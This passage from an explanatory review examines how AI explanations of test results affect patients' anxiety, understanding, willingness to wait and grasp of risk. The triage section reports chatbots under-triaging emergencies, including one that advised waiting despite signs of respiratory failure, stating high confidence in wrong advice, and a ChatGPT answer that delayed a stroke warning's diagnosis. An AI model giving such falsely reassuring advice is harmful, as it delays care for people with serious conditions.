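As in the studies described earlier, readers' opinions of an AI explanation can improve far more than this. In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 100 adults in a German radiology waiting area either an original brain MRI report or a version simplified by GPT-4o. The readers didn't know AI was involved. They rated the simplified version 1.31 to 2.10 standard deviations higher, more than ten times the gain on Alarifi's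 quiz. The researchers didn't test comprehension or use an anxiety scale. Their closest measure to anxiety was a question about feeling uncertain after reading, which they averaged with questions about empathy and trustworthiness. That combined score improved the least.

For anxiety in Alarifi's trial, the same kind of calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.13 points on the five-point scale, so the AI version is unlikely to have had more than a small effect on these readers. Alarifi and colleagues take this as evidence against a common belief among radiologists that reports make patients anxious because patients can't understand them. It's a weak test of that belief, because the original report hadn't confused these readers much.

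We also can't learn much about actual patients from the trial. Volunteers earning 25 cents had little reason to read the report closely and no reason to fear it. Most had a degree, 93% were between 30 and 49, and only five were 60 or older, so the trial mostly left out the people who find reports hardest and many of those who have the most scans. The researchers used only one report, so they couldn't see whether worry rises for a serious finding and falls for a harmless one.

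### Does understanding cause worry?

Volunteers who did better on the quiz tended to be slightly more anxious. The correlation was 0.182, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Anxiety was somewhat more strongly correlated with health literacy (0.283), which the researchers measured with a reading test. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in anxiety associated with each measure, about 3% for quiz scores and 8% for health literacy.

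Alarifi and colleagues call this the "paradox of clarity". They suggest that jargon can protect people because those who don't understand it can stay hopeful. A reader who learns what a "lesion" is, but not that the lesion is harmless, has a new reason to worry. This is plausible, but the correlation has at least three other possible explanations.

Worry may improve understanding. A volunteer who vividly imagines that the scan is hers will probably read the report more carefully and do better on the quiz.

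Careless answers could also produce the correlation. Someone who clicks at random will average about 3 on the anxiety questions, slightly below the overall average of 3.23, and will do badly on both the quiz and the reading test. With enough such people, low scores and lower anxiety would go together even if understanding had no effect on anxiety. There is some sign of this in the data. Although most volunteers said they had degrees, 73% scored below "adequate" on the health literacy test, which measures fairly basic reading. Either many weren't trying, or some had exaggerated their education.

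The worry may instead have been reasonable, since people who understand a report of something serious ought to worry more. In the prostate study described earlier, a plain report raised worry about high-risk cancer and lowered it about low-risk cancer. The correlation in Alarifi's trial might therefore disappear or reverse with a more reassuring report.

Randomisation could in principle show whether better understanding makes people more anxious (the "paradox of clarity"), because it gives some people a clearer text regardless of how anxious or careful they are. But the AI version raised understanding by only 0.12 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation of 0.182 between understanding and anxiety were causal, anxiety would have risen by about 0.02 standard deviations (0.12 × 0.182). The trial was far too small to detect that, so its result is equally consistent with the paradox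 being real or not.

### Studies in which worry fell

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger change at a heart hospital in Xiamen, China. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, they used DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). Each explanation compared the new scan with the patient's previous one and answered questions the patient was likely to have. A clinician reviewed every explanation before the patient saw it.

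The researchers enrolled 100 patients who had previously been in the hospital with heart failure or a heart attack. These patients filled in the STAI-6, a six-question anxiety scale with totals from 6 to 24, at three points:

| When patients answered | Average anxiety |
| --- | --- |
| After the scan | 8.38 |
| After reading the original report | 20.14 |
| After reading the AI explanation | 12.78 |

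Patients' anxiety fell by about 36% after the AI explanation but stayed well above its level before they read anything. The explanation reversed only about 63% of the rise that followed the original report. The 85 relatives who took part rated the explanation's help with anxiety at 4.59 out of 5, almost the same as the patients' 4.56, but this rating is their opinion of the explanation rather than a measured fall in their anxiety.

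There was no control group, and anxiety could easily have fallen without the AI explanation. The shock of reading an alarming report may fade within minutes. Average scores near the top of a scale also tend to drop the next time people answer, which statisticians call regression to the mean. And patients who expect an explanation to help may say that it did. Sun and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe the 36% as an upper bound. They argue that a control group wasn't feasible because withholding the original report would have been unethical. But they could have given everyone the original report and asked half the patients to repeat the anxiety questions before reading the AI explanation.

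Anxiety scores on this scale can fall without an AI explanation. *Anxiety responses and testing intentions among gay and bisexual men* compared men who used an AI tool that estimated their risk of sexually transmitted infections with men who used a website. Median anxiety rose from 10 to 11 in the AI group and fell in the website group.

The Xiamen scores also look odd. STAI-6 totals are whole numbers, so the average of 8.38 and standard deviation of 0.49 reported after the scan are possible only if every patient scored either 8 or 9. The scores after the original report exactly match what 62 patients scoring 19 and the other 38 scoring 22 would produce. Patients answered anonymously on paper, so their scores should vary much more. In the sexual health study, by comparison, the middle half of the starting scores ranged from 8 to 13. There may be an innocent explanation, but the size of the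 fall deserves little trust.

Anxiety also fell in the Chinese radiology study, *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability*. The researchers first compared three models on 320 reports, then ran the 800-patient test described earlier. The abstract calls the fall in anxiety significant but doesn't give its size or mention a control group. If the study compared the same patients before and after reading, their anxiety could have fallen anyway, especially if they expected to see a doctor soon.

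RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a third study, in which 1,815 volunteers were less anxious after reading AI summaries. They too had read the original reports first, so part of the relief in such studies may come from the order of reading. The explanations themselves could still account for some of it. Heart patients reading about their own hearts had a fear that an explanation could relieve, while most of Alarifi's volunteers probably did not.

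### Frightening words and frightening findings

Liz Salmi, who works for OpenNotes and has had a malignant brain tumour, says in the UCHealth article that she was offended when she first read the word "unremarkable" in an MRI report, and only later found out that it meant normal. Another time, she shared her pathology report with a relative before speaking to her neurosurgeon, and its language sent them "spiraling with worry". A plain-language version would have prevented the misunderstanding about "unremarkable". It might also have made the pathology report less bewildering, but it would not have changed the diagnosis.

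The effect of clearer text on worry should therefore depend on both the original wording and the finding:

| Original wording | Finding | What a clear explanation should do to worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Unremarkable" | Normal | Lower it |
| "4 mm solid nodule" | Usually harmless | Lower it, if the reader is at low risk |
| "Prostatic adenocarcinoma", high-risk | Serious, but many readers don't recognise it as cancer | Raise it |
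| "Malignant brain tumour" | Serious, and most readers know it | Change it little |

A study that averaged worry across all four results could find no change even if the explanations had worked perfectly. It would be better to measure whether people's worry moved closer to the level their result warranted.

Lin says that patients worry about what the words mean, when they can talk to their doctor, and what the result implies for their health. Plain wording helps with the first worry, but it doesn't let patients talk to their doctor any sooner. In the portal survey, 12.6% of the people who answered the question about follow-up said that nobody had contacted them about their result.

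An explanation must draw on information about the patient to address what a result implies, as the one in Xiamen did. Someone with chronic heart failure often wants to know whether her heart has got worse since the last scan. Patients with heart failure rated the explanations 4.92 out of 5 for addressing their concerns, while heart attack patients rated them 3.70. The researchers warn that this comparison is exploratory, and it comes from the same study as the odd anxiety scores. But it makes sense that "your heart is pumping about as well as it did in March" would comfort a patient more than a definition of "ejection fraction", the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. If her heart had got worse, a comparison with the earlier scan would rightly worry her.

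An AI explanation can also cause worry that the original report gave no reason for. When Sun and colleagues tested their system on 60 old cases, it wrongly inferred in one that the patient needed a pacemaker. In the Colorado study described earlier, some of GPT-4's summaries overstated minor findings such as "mild sinus disease" and recommended unnecessary follow-up, according to UCHealth.

In AXA Health's *AXA research shows AI is driving people to delay care*, 35% of UK users said using AI had made them more anxious, and 63% said it had at least sometimes made minor symptoms sound more serious. The survey comes from a health insurer, and these answers concern health questions in general rather than test results.

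### Checking again and again

For some people, reassurance helps keep anxiety going. Psychologists call repeated online health searching cyberchondria when it accompanies growing distress and continues despite the harm it does. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites pooled research in which cyberchondria correlated with health anxiety at 0.63. *Cyberchondria in Older Adults and Its Relationship With Cognitive Fusion* describes a cycle in which checking brings brief relief, the anxiety returns and the person checks again.

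*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking their symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. If AI explanations of test results have the same opposite effects, the most anxious readers could be harmed even when the average change is zero, as it was in Alarifi's trial.

Chatbots could make checking worse. The woman with the slightly high ALT can ask her doctor about it once or twice, but she can ask a chatbot twenty times in one night and may get a slightly different answer each time. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* suggests that fluent but inconsistent answers could prolong a person's uncertainty, though it also states that there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria.

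The closest evidence comes from people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which distressing thoughts drive people to repeat acts that briefly relieve them. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, read 100 posts about AI from an online OCD forum and found 31 that described compulsions involving AI, such as repeatedly asking a chatbot for reassurance. One person kept asking about a possible pregnancy. Another found a chatbot harder to give up than Google because its answers were more specific. A third had switched from asking friends to asking ChatGPT, and thought the friends had mistaken the silence for recovery. One person reported that ChatGPT had eventually refused to give more reassurance.

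These posts show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Only Barkhuff categorised them, and people who are happy with a chatbot have less reason to write to a support forum. The posts also weren't about test results. *Cyberchondria and Health Anxiety in Patients Visiting Hematology Outpatient Clinic* concerns patients for whom blood tests are routine, but it found no research on whether AI use affects health anxiety in people with blood diseases.

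Researchers do not seem to have studied how often people return to a chatbot about the same test result, or how they feel afterwards. The anxiety scores from Xiamen and from Alarifi's trial don't show either, because both teams measured anxiety straight after reading, which is when people in a cycle of repeated checking feel better.

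## Can an explanation make people wait when they should act?

Worry makes people call a doctor, so a reader who feels calmer after an AI explanation may decide that her result can wait. That is sensible for some results and dangerous for others. Volunteers who read AI explanations say they would wait longer, even when a scan looks suspicious for cancer. Researchers don't yet know whether patients actually wait longer, or whether the delay harms them.

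### Warranted reassurance and over-reassurance

Whether it is right to wait depends on the result:

| | Reader acts promptly | Reader waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result needs prompt action | Timely care | Care-seeking delay |
| Result does not need prompt action | Needless call or visit | Appropriate waiting |

Reassurance is warranted when it lowers a person's worry or urgency to the level that the result justifies. An explanation that lowers it further over-reassures her, and if her result is serious, she may contact a clinician later than she should, which is called a care-seeking delay.

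Patients who worry less don't always wait longer to seek care. A patient who worries too little may still get care on time because her clinic phones her, while a terrified patient may put off calling because she can't bear to hear bad news. Researchers who want to know whether explanations cause harmful delays therefore have to measure what people do as well as how they feel.

An accurate explanation can still over-reassure. "Most spots like this are harmless" is true of small lung nodules, but a reader may take it to mean "mine is harmless" and skip the repeat scan that would have caught a harmful one. Leaving something out can have the same effect, and radiologists in the Munich trial found severe omissions in 4% of the simplified reports.

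### Three lung scans and 1,815 volunteers

The most direct evidence on waiting comes from the lung-screening survey mentioned earlier. Juan Serna, Jae Ho Sohn and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published it in *Radiology Advances* in 2026 as *Self-reported comprehension of large language model-generated summaries of lung cancer screening reports*. They had a secure version of ChatGPT simplify three real, de-identified CT reports from UCSF's files, and a radiologist checked the results for accuracy. According to RSNA, the team chose lung screening because the reports can easily make people anxious and often contain confusing findings.

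*AI Summaries Clarify Lung Screening Results* describes a study of 1,815 US adults, run over five days in July 2025. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits research volunteers, and as a group nearly matched the US population. The researchers asked them to think like patients. Participants read the original of each report and then the AI version. After each text, they gave self-ratings and answered questions about the main finding and the expected next step.

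After the AI version, anxiety fell for all three scans. For all three, more people also said they would wait for a scheduled appointment instead of trying to reach their doctor the same day:

| Scan | Anxiety | Willingness to wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sign of cancer | Fell | Rose |
| No sign of cancer, but complex incidental findings | Fell | Rose the most |
| Suspicious for cancer | Fell | Rose, but less markedly |

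Understanding also improved with the summaries. Most volunteers had already grasped the main finding of the clear scan from the original report. The biggest gains were in knowing the next step after the more complicated scans, where many had struggled at first. But some people still got the next step wrong when the scan called for action. The volunteers seem to have noticed a gap. More than half rated the summaries extremely helpful, but the most common request was for clearer guidance on next steps and urgency, which people need to decide whether to wait.

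Anxiety about the suspicious scan fell, even though plain wording raised worry about high-risk cancer in the prostate study described earlier. The standard prostate reports had left many readers unaware of the cancer, whereas readers of the original lung report may already have gathered that cancer was possible. If so, the AI version could have replaced a vague fear with a definite next step, and they would have been right to feel better. The most important group here is the volunteers who both misidentified the next step and chose to wait, but separate totals for the two questions don't show how many did both.

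As noted earlier, part of the fall in anxiety may come from reading the original report first. The order could also have affected the other answers, because someone who has just answered a question about the next step will probably look for that step in the text that follows. No group read the original twice, so some of the new willingness to wait might have appeared without any AI. But people read both pairs in the same order, so order alone doesn't easily explain why the shift was larger for the incidental findings than for the suspicious scan, and the content of the summaries probably mattered too. The fixed order also resembles what many patients do at home when they open a report, get stuck and then ask a chatbot.

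The explanations may have over-reassured volunteers with lower health literacy, whose anxiety fell more than other volunteers' even though they did not consistently gain more understanding. Volunteers who rated their English lower also had larger falls in anxiety, but they gained the most in tested understanding. The volunteers with lower health literacy may instead have started out more anxious, which would have left more room for their anxiety to fall. Few people rated their health literacy as low, so this result is only a reason to look more closely.

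Sohn Lab's *Advancing Patient-Centered Radiology Reporting with LLMs* offers a more hopeful interpretation of the same results, suggesting that AI may help reduce disparities in access to understandable medical information. That seems right for people with weaker English, but for people with lower health literacy, it depends on whether their relief was justified.

### When waiting is the right choice

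A lung-screening result rarely requires a same-day phone call. Radiologists sort these scans with Lung-RADS, a scale from the American College of Radiology. *Two-Phase Occupational Screening in Coal-Fired Power Plant Workers* describes a programme in which people in categories 1 and 2 were due another scan in a year and people in category 3 in six months. Category 4A, which is more suspicious, called for further tests, such as a more detailed scan or a tissue sample. Even those tests take time to arrange, so a volunteer who would wait for an appointment next week to discuss a suspicious scan is choosing reasonably.

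The choice is much less reasonable if the appointment is three months away or doesn't exist. Serna and colleagues asked about a scheduled follow-up appointment, so their volunteers could assume there was one. Real patients can't always assume that, since some in the 2022 portal survey never heard from anyone about their result.

AuntMinnie's *Are positive LCS results communicated to patients effectively?* describes a study by Henderson and colleagues in which clinics moved from passive to more active ways of contacting people as their scans raised more suspicion of lung cancer. Waiting is therefore somewhat safer for patients with more suspicious scans, because someone is more likely to call them, but this doesn't protect patients whose clinic has lost track of them.

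Less worry is usually good for people with small lung nodules. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a review of how patients learn about diagnoses, describes a survey of 2,049 people with lung nodules. Nearly half reported some distress about the nodule six to eight weeks later, and 7.2% reported severe distress. People whose clinicians had not promptly told them about the nodule were more distressed. Only about 5.9% of the people in the underlying trial responded, so the percentages may be quite different for the rest.

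The same review describes a project in which 101 patients with solid nodules of 3 to 8 mm received a fact sheet, with no AI involved. Afterwards, 84 said they were less anxious, and their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.2 to 8.1 out of 10. The project had no control group, but these were real patients with the same kind of nodule as the invented 44-year-old woman. A plain explanation appears to have relieved most of them of mostly unnecessary worry.

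Many people failed to return for follow-up long before AI explanations existed. *Lung Cancer Screening and Interception* cites a registry of more than a million people who had a first screening scan, of whom only 22.3% had the recommended follow-up scans. An AI explanation that makes the next step clear might help. The same summary could make a reader less likely to phone today but more likely to attend her scan next year. Asking only whether she would call the same day would measure the apparent risk and miss this possible benefit.

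### How one shift can help and harm

Suppose that 1,000 people open a test result (all numbers here are invented). For 100 of them the result needs prompt action, and for the other 900 it can wait for a routine appointment. With only the original report, 80 of the 100 and 450 of the 900 would call a clinician promptly.

Suppose an AI explanation calms everyone equally, so the share who call drops by 20 percentage points in both groups. The last column of the table describes a different explanation, which calms people with harmless results and alerts people with serious ones.

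| | Original report only | AI explanation that calms everyone | AI explanation that matches the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs action, calls promptly | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| Needs action, waits | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Can wait, calls anyway | 450 | 270 | 240 |
| Can wait, waits | 450 | 630 | 660 |
| **Everyone who waits** | **470** | **670** | **670** |

The calming explanation prevents 180 needless calls but doubles the number of delays from 20 to 40. The explanation that matches the result prevents 210 needless calls and halves the number of delays from 20 to 10. Both raise the number of people who wait from 470 to 670, so a researcher who reported only that total would give the two explanations the same score.

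Whether the calming explanation does more good than harm depends partly on how common serious results are. If the same shift affects both groups, and p is the share of results that need prompt action, then:

needless calls prevented for each added delay = (1 − p) / p

If 10% of results are serious and a calming explanation makes everyone equally more likely to wait, it leads nine more people without a serious result to wait for each additional person with one who delays. If 1% are serious, the ratio is 99 to 1. Neither ratio depends on how much the explanation increases waiting. A calming explanation therefore looks better when serious results are rare, but each person with a serious result still faces the same 20-point rise in the chance of delay.

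Whether the ratio is acceptable also depends on how much harm a delay does. If one delay does more harm than nine needless calls, the calming explanation does more harm than good in the example. A delay would plainly do that much harm if the patient had a dangerously high potassium level, but waiting a few extra days over a suspicious nodule might do none. Needless calls do harm too, because they take up time that clinicians could give to someone else. Sohn told RSNA that his colleagues in primary care were getting more calls from patients about their reports.

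The responses of the volunteers in the lung-screening survey fell between the two AI columns. Their willingness to wait rose less for the suspicious scan than for the incidental findings, so the summaries didn't calm everyone equally. But it still rose for the suspicious scan. If that scan called for prompt contact, an explanation that fully matched the result would have left their willingness to wait unchanged or lowered it.

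### Why easy text might make people wait

The simplest explanation for the shift is that people acted on what they had read. A summary that describes an incidental finding as common and harmless gives its reader a good reason not to phone. Research on popular science suggests that how easy a text is to read may also have a separate effect.

In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and colleagues had lay people read real science articles, some written for the public and some for experts. Readers agreed more with the claims in the articles for the public and were more confident in their own judgement of them, which the researchers call the easiness effect. Their earlier paper, *The seduction of easiness* (2012), similarly reported that easier texts made people more willing to rely on their own evaluation of a scientific claim, even though they knew little about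 the subject. An easy text gives readers few reminders of the expertise behind it, so they may underestimate how much they still need an expert.

Like the woman with the lung nodule, a reader who gets stuck on jargon in a medical report may call her doctor for that reason alone, while one who can follow every sentence may feel able to decide without help. Difficult wording may therefore act as a crude safeguard, because it sends people to a clinician whether or not they need one.

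The lung-screening results fit this account, since volunteers became more confident about the next step and more willing to wait, but they fit the simpler one equally well. To tell the two apart, researchers could test two explanations with the same facts and advice, one easier to read than the other. If people who read the easier one were more willing to wait, the ease of reading would be responsible.

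The easiness effect may not apply to people reading their own test results. Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues studied what people thought of scientific claims, and those readers had nothing to lose by agreeing with an article about somebody else's research. A person reading about her own lungs has a strong motive to check, and if she suspects cancer, she may call a doctor however well she understands the text.

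### When the chatbot advises waiting

The explanations discussed so far mostly leave the decision to the reader. But a person who pastes a result into a chatbot can also ask whether she needs to see a doctor, and the answer may be wrong. Triage is deciding how urgently someone needs care, and under-triage is advising less urgent care than clinicians judge necessary.

*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, lists summarising test results among the low-stakes uses in which chatbots can help, and contrasts this with their limits in triage. This distinction between explanation and triage is useful but hard to maintain in practice, because a summary that describes a value as "slightly high" gives the reader an idea of how urgent it is, and the stakes depend on the value.

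The best-known test of triage by a consumer health chatbot appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, examined ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three doctors set the right level of urgency for each using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers then varied each case in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms. That made 960 conversations. In each, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels:

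- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It also over-triaged about 65% of the non-urgent cases by recommending a doctor when home care would have been enough, according to Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026). Any error at either end of the urgency scale must be toward the middle, so a wrong rating is always too low for an emergency and too high for one of the mildest cases. A chatbot that leaned toward the middle of the scale in uncertain cases would make both mistakes.

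ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but in one asthma case it advised waiting even though its own explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure. The medical facts in that answer were correct, so checking only those would have missed the problem with the advice.

Half of the 60 cases gave only symptoms and history. The other half added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory values, so the study is partly relevant to test results. But it assessed only the advice, which no patient saw. A woman struggling to breathe might ignore a suggestion to wait two days. Digital Health Insights expects people in urgent need to take the final recommendation at face value. That is plausible, but the study did not examine it.

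OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how people are meant to use ChatGPT Health. It is designed for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, but the researchers sent a single message. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that their cases were unusually clear and complete, so real patients, who leave things out and contradict themselves, would be unlikely to get better advice. Both arguments are reasonable. A real patient's first message is probably worse than a doctor's summary, but a good follow-up question can make up for that.

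### How well the result holds up

The 52% figure describes how ChatGPT Health handled only two illnesses. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that only four of the 60 cases in the released data had emergency care as their single correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each case appeared in 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in 33 of the 64 answers. In the basic version of each case, without the added social pressures, it got three of the four right.

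Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the basic versions of all 60 cases to six general models current in early 2026, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original instructions, the models chose an acceptable level of urgency 81.8% of the time, close to ChatGPT Health's 80.0% on the same cases. On the four emergencies, under-triage depended heavily on how the researchers asked:

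| How the researchers put the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original structured text with exam-style instructions | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | The model's own words | 50% |

In every case behind the 50% under-triage rate, the model had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no same-day level, so the researchers scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours" and therefore as under-triage. The rate looks alarming because people normally get answers in words, but advice to get same-day care is very different from advice to wait and see. Same-day care may still be too slow for someone whose breathing is failing.

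In an earlier experiment, the same team found that format had the opposite effect. In the team's own version of the asthma case, one Google model chose emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to reply with a letter and in all 25 when it could use its own words. Together, the experiments suggest that a single under-triage rate for a chatbot means little unless readers know how the researchers asked the question and scored the answer.

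The retest doesn't show that the chatbots are safe, however. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. Their main comparison also left out the versions in which someone played down the symptoms, which may be the hardest. When they tried all 16 versions of two of the emergencies on two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 asthma versions and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis versions, and did particularly badly when someone had played down the symptoms. The scoring of the free-text answers is another weakness, because the two AI models that did it were among the six being tested. A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, judged 20 safe.

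About 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report. For example, a chatbot might tell someone with asthma to see a doctor today, but to go to hospital at once if she can't finish a sentence. This is often good advice, and a doctor on the phone might say the same, but it leaves the last step of triage to the patient. Similarly, "no routine follow-up in a low-risk patient" leaves the reader to work out whether she is low-risk. A test of chatbots can't show whether people carry out such checks correctly.

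Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 cases on OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that looks up medical literature before it answers. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, they report that its mistakes tended toward caution. Under-triage is therefore not inevitable for a system built on a language model, although this one is not intended for patients.

Patients can't rely on a chatbot's own confidence to spot bad advice. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots rated their confidence in their advice on mental health cases. They reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 answers that treated an emergency as less urgent than it was.

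### Have real patients come to harm?

There is at least one published medical case of delay. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who relied on ChatGPT to assess symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can come before a stroke. The doctors concluded that ChatGPT's mistaken answer significantly delayed his treatment. Because the patient asked about symptoms rather than a test result, and the answer was wrong, the case doesn't show that an accurate explanation of a result can over-reassure its reader. A single case also can't show how often such delays happen, or how many people a chatbot has sent to hospital in time.

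Lawsuits add little evidence so far. In July 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* linked to its report on a man who is suing OpenAI over alleged bad medical advice. The suit is not evidence of over-reassurance, because the claim is unproven and bad advice is a much broader complaint than delayed care after a misread test result.

Surveys in which people say AI made them put off care are also weak evidence on this point. People are poor judges of what they would have done without the AI, and some of these surveys, such as AXA Health's, weren't specific to test results.

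No published study appears to have measured how long patients waited to contact a clinician after reading an AI explanation of their own result, compared with similar patients who had only the original report. The lung-screening survey comes closest, but its volunteers had no result to act on.

One obstacle is the number of patients such a study would need. Suppose that 20% of people with a result needing prompt action delay when they have only the original report, and that an AI explanation raises this to 25%. These percentages are invented, but an increase of that size would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a randomised trial would need about 1,100 people with such results in each group. If one result in ten needed prompt action, as in the earlier example, the researchers would have to enrol about 22,000 patients, compared with 200 in the Munich trial.

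## How does the framing of risk change what people believe and do?

When an AI mentions a risk, it has to choose how to express it. This choice, which researchers call risk framing, can change how large the risk seems. Suppose a result raises someone's chance of a disease from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. An AI could accurately write that the risk has doubled, that it is 2 in 1,000, or that it is still very low.

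Researchers have studied the framing of risk for decades, mostly with text and graphics that people made. Far fewer studies have used AI-written text. The older experiments are still useful because readers probably respond to the word "doubled" in much the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. However, those experiments can't show which framings a chatbot tends to choose.

Framing can change what people believe about a risk, what they intend to do about it, and what they actually do. Most experiments measure only beliefs and intentions.

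### Relative and absolute risk

An absolute risk is the share of people to whom something happens. A relative risk is one absolute risk divided by another, so it doesn't show how large either one is. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested the difference on readers of a real BBC News story in March 2019, without involving AI. The story linked mushrooms to mild cognitive impairment, a modest decline in memory or thinking. Some readers learned that about 19 in 100 people who ate few mushrooms had the condition, compared with 9 in 100 of those who ate more. Other readers learned only that eating more mushrooms lowered the chances by 50%.

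Both versions come from the same two numbers:

absolute reduction = 19 in 100 − 9 in 100 = 10 in 100, or 10 percentage points

relative reduction = (19 − 9) / 19 ≈ 53%, which the story rounded to 50%

Readers can work out the reduction of about 50% from the risks of 19 in 100 and 9 in 100, but not the other way around. A fall from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 is also a 50% reduction, but it means 1 fewer case per 1,000 people instead of 100.

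The analysis covered 1,093 readers. Of these, 189 had seen only the 50% figure and had to estimate the two absolute risks, and 97% of them got the numbers wrong. Their median error for the higher risk was 11 percentage points. The median error was zero among readers who had seen the absolute numbers and only had to recall them. Thirty of the 189 even gave numbers that implied eating mushrooms made the condition more likely.

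The comparison is uneven because one group had to guess numbers that the other had to remember. But someone who reads a relative risk at home also has to guess. The guessers did well as a group, with median estimates of 17 and 9, because the high and low guesses cancelled out. This doesn't help an individual reader, and Farmer and colleagues doubt that the same would happen with a rare disease.

Readers found the two versions equally interesting and equally easy to understand, except that those who had seen only the 50% rated theirs harder to understand if they had to estimate the absolute risks first. Being asked for estimates probably made them notice that they were missing something, and someone reading an AI explanation usually isn't asked. The participants were also self-selected, and 80% had a degree, so other readers might make larger errors.

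Relative risks affect choices as well as estimates. Farmer and colleagues describe an older experiment in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they read about its benefit in relative terms, but only 15% would when the same benefit was given in absolute terms. In another, 90% of patients judged a drug effective from the relative figure and 67% from the absolute one. Doctors gave almost the same answers (94% and 68%), so medical training seems to offer little protection. The treatments in these experiments were imagined. The reviews summarised in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* also found that relative figures make a treatment look more effective and people more likely to choose it.

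Another way to express a benefit is the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the absolute reduction. If mushrooms really caused the difference in the BBC story, the number needed to treat would be 10, so ten people would have to eat more mushrooms for one of them to avoid the condition. Patients understand this number poorly, though it looks simple, according to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids.

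### A positive test in counts of people

Counting people, as in the earlier example of false positives, is the easiest way to work out how likely a person with a positive test is to be ill. In this invented example, 1,000 people without symptoms take a screening test:

- 20 of them (2%) have the disease.
- The test detects 80% of people who have the disease.
- It wrongly flags 10% of people who don't.

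The test flags 16 of the 20 people who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are healthy, which makes 114 positive results.

chance of disease after a positive test = 16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

An AI explanation could describe that one result in several accurate ways:

| Form | What the explanation might contain |
| --- | --- |
| Relative risk | "This result makes the disease seven times as likely." |
| Count of people who are ill | "About 14 of every 100 people with this result have the disease." |
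| Count of people who are healthy | "About 86 of every 100 people with this result do not have the disease." |
| Performance of the test | "This test detects 80% of cases." |
| Verbal label | "The disease is possible but unlikely." |

The sentence about the test's performance is probably the most misleading, because a reader could easily mistake the 80% for her own chance of being ill. The two counts contain the same information, but readers may react to them differently. In one experiment that Farmer and colleagues describe, 68% of doctors judged a drug effective when they read that it lowered mortality, and 52% did when they read the same benefit described as a rise in survival.

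Suppose another 1,000 people take the same test because they have symptoms, and 200 of them have the disease. The test flags 160 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are healthy, so the chance of disease after a positive result is 160 / 240, or about 67%. In relative terms, a positive result makes the disease about three times as likely as before. The person with symptoms would read "three times as likely" and the person without them "seven times as likely", although the person with symptoms is nearly five times as likely to be ill.

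The counts avoid this mistake, but only if the AI model has the right starting figure. That figure depends on whether the test was done for screening or because of symptoms, which a chatbot cannot tell if it is given only the word "positive".

*Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025) examined how well AI text meets standards for communicating risk. In the study, 300 lay people used ChatGPT, Gemini or Mistral's Le Chat to learn about breast or prostate cancer screening. Raters scored the answers on two checklists for health information, which cover, for example, whether a text gives benefits and harms as numbers. Participants who asked without guidance got answers that earned about 17% of the possible points on one checklist and 13% on the other. About half of the participants first read a short tip on what to ask, and the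 answers they got scored moderately higher. Even with the researchers' own detailed prompts, ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half of the possible points.

Part of the problem was that the questions were short, typically seven words. A request to "tell me about breast cancer screening" does little to prompt a chatbot to give the figures for mammograms. The checklists also award points for things unrelated to framing, such as references, so the scores don't show how often the answers left out absolute risks. And the study was about whether to have a test, not what a result means.

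### Verbal labels

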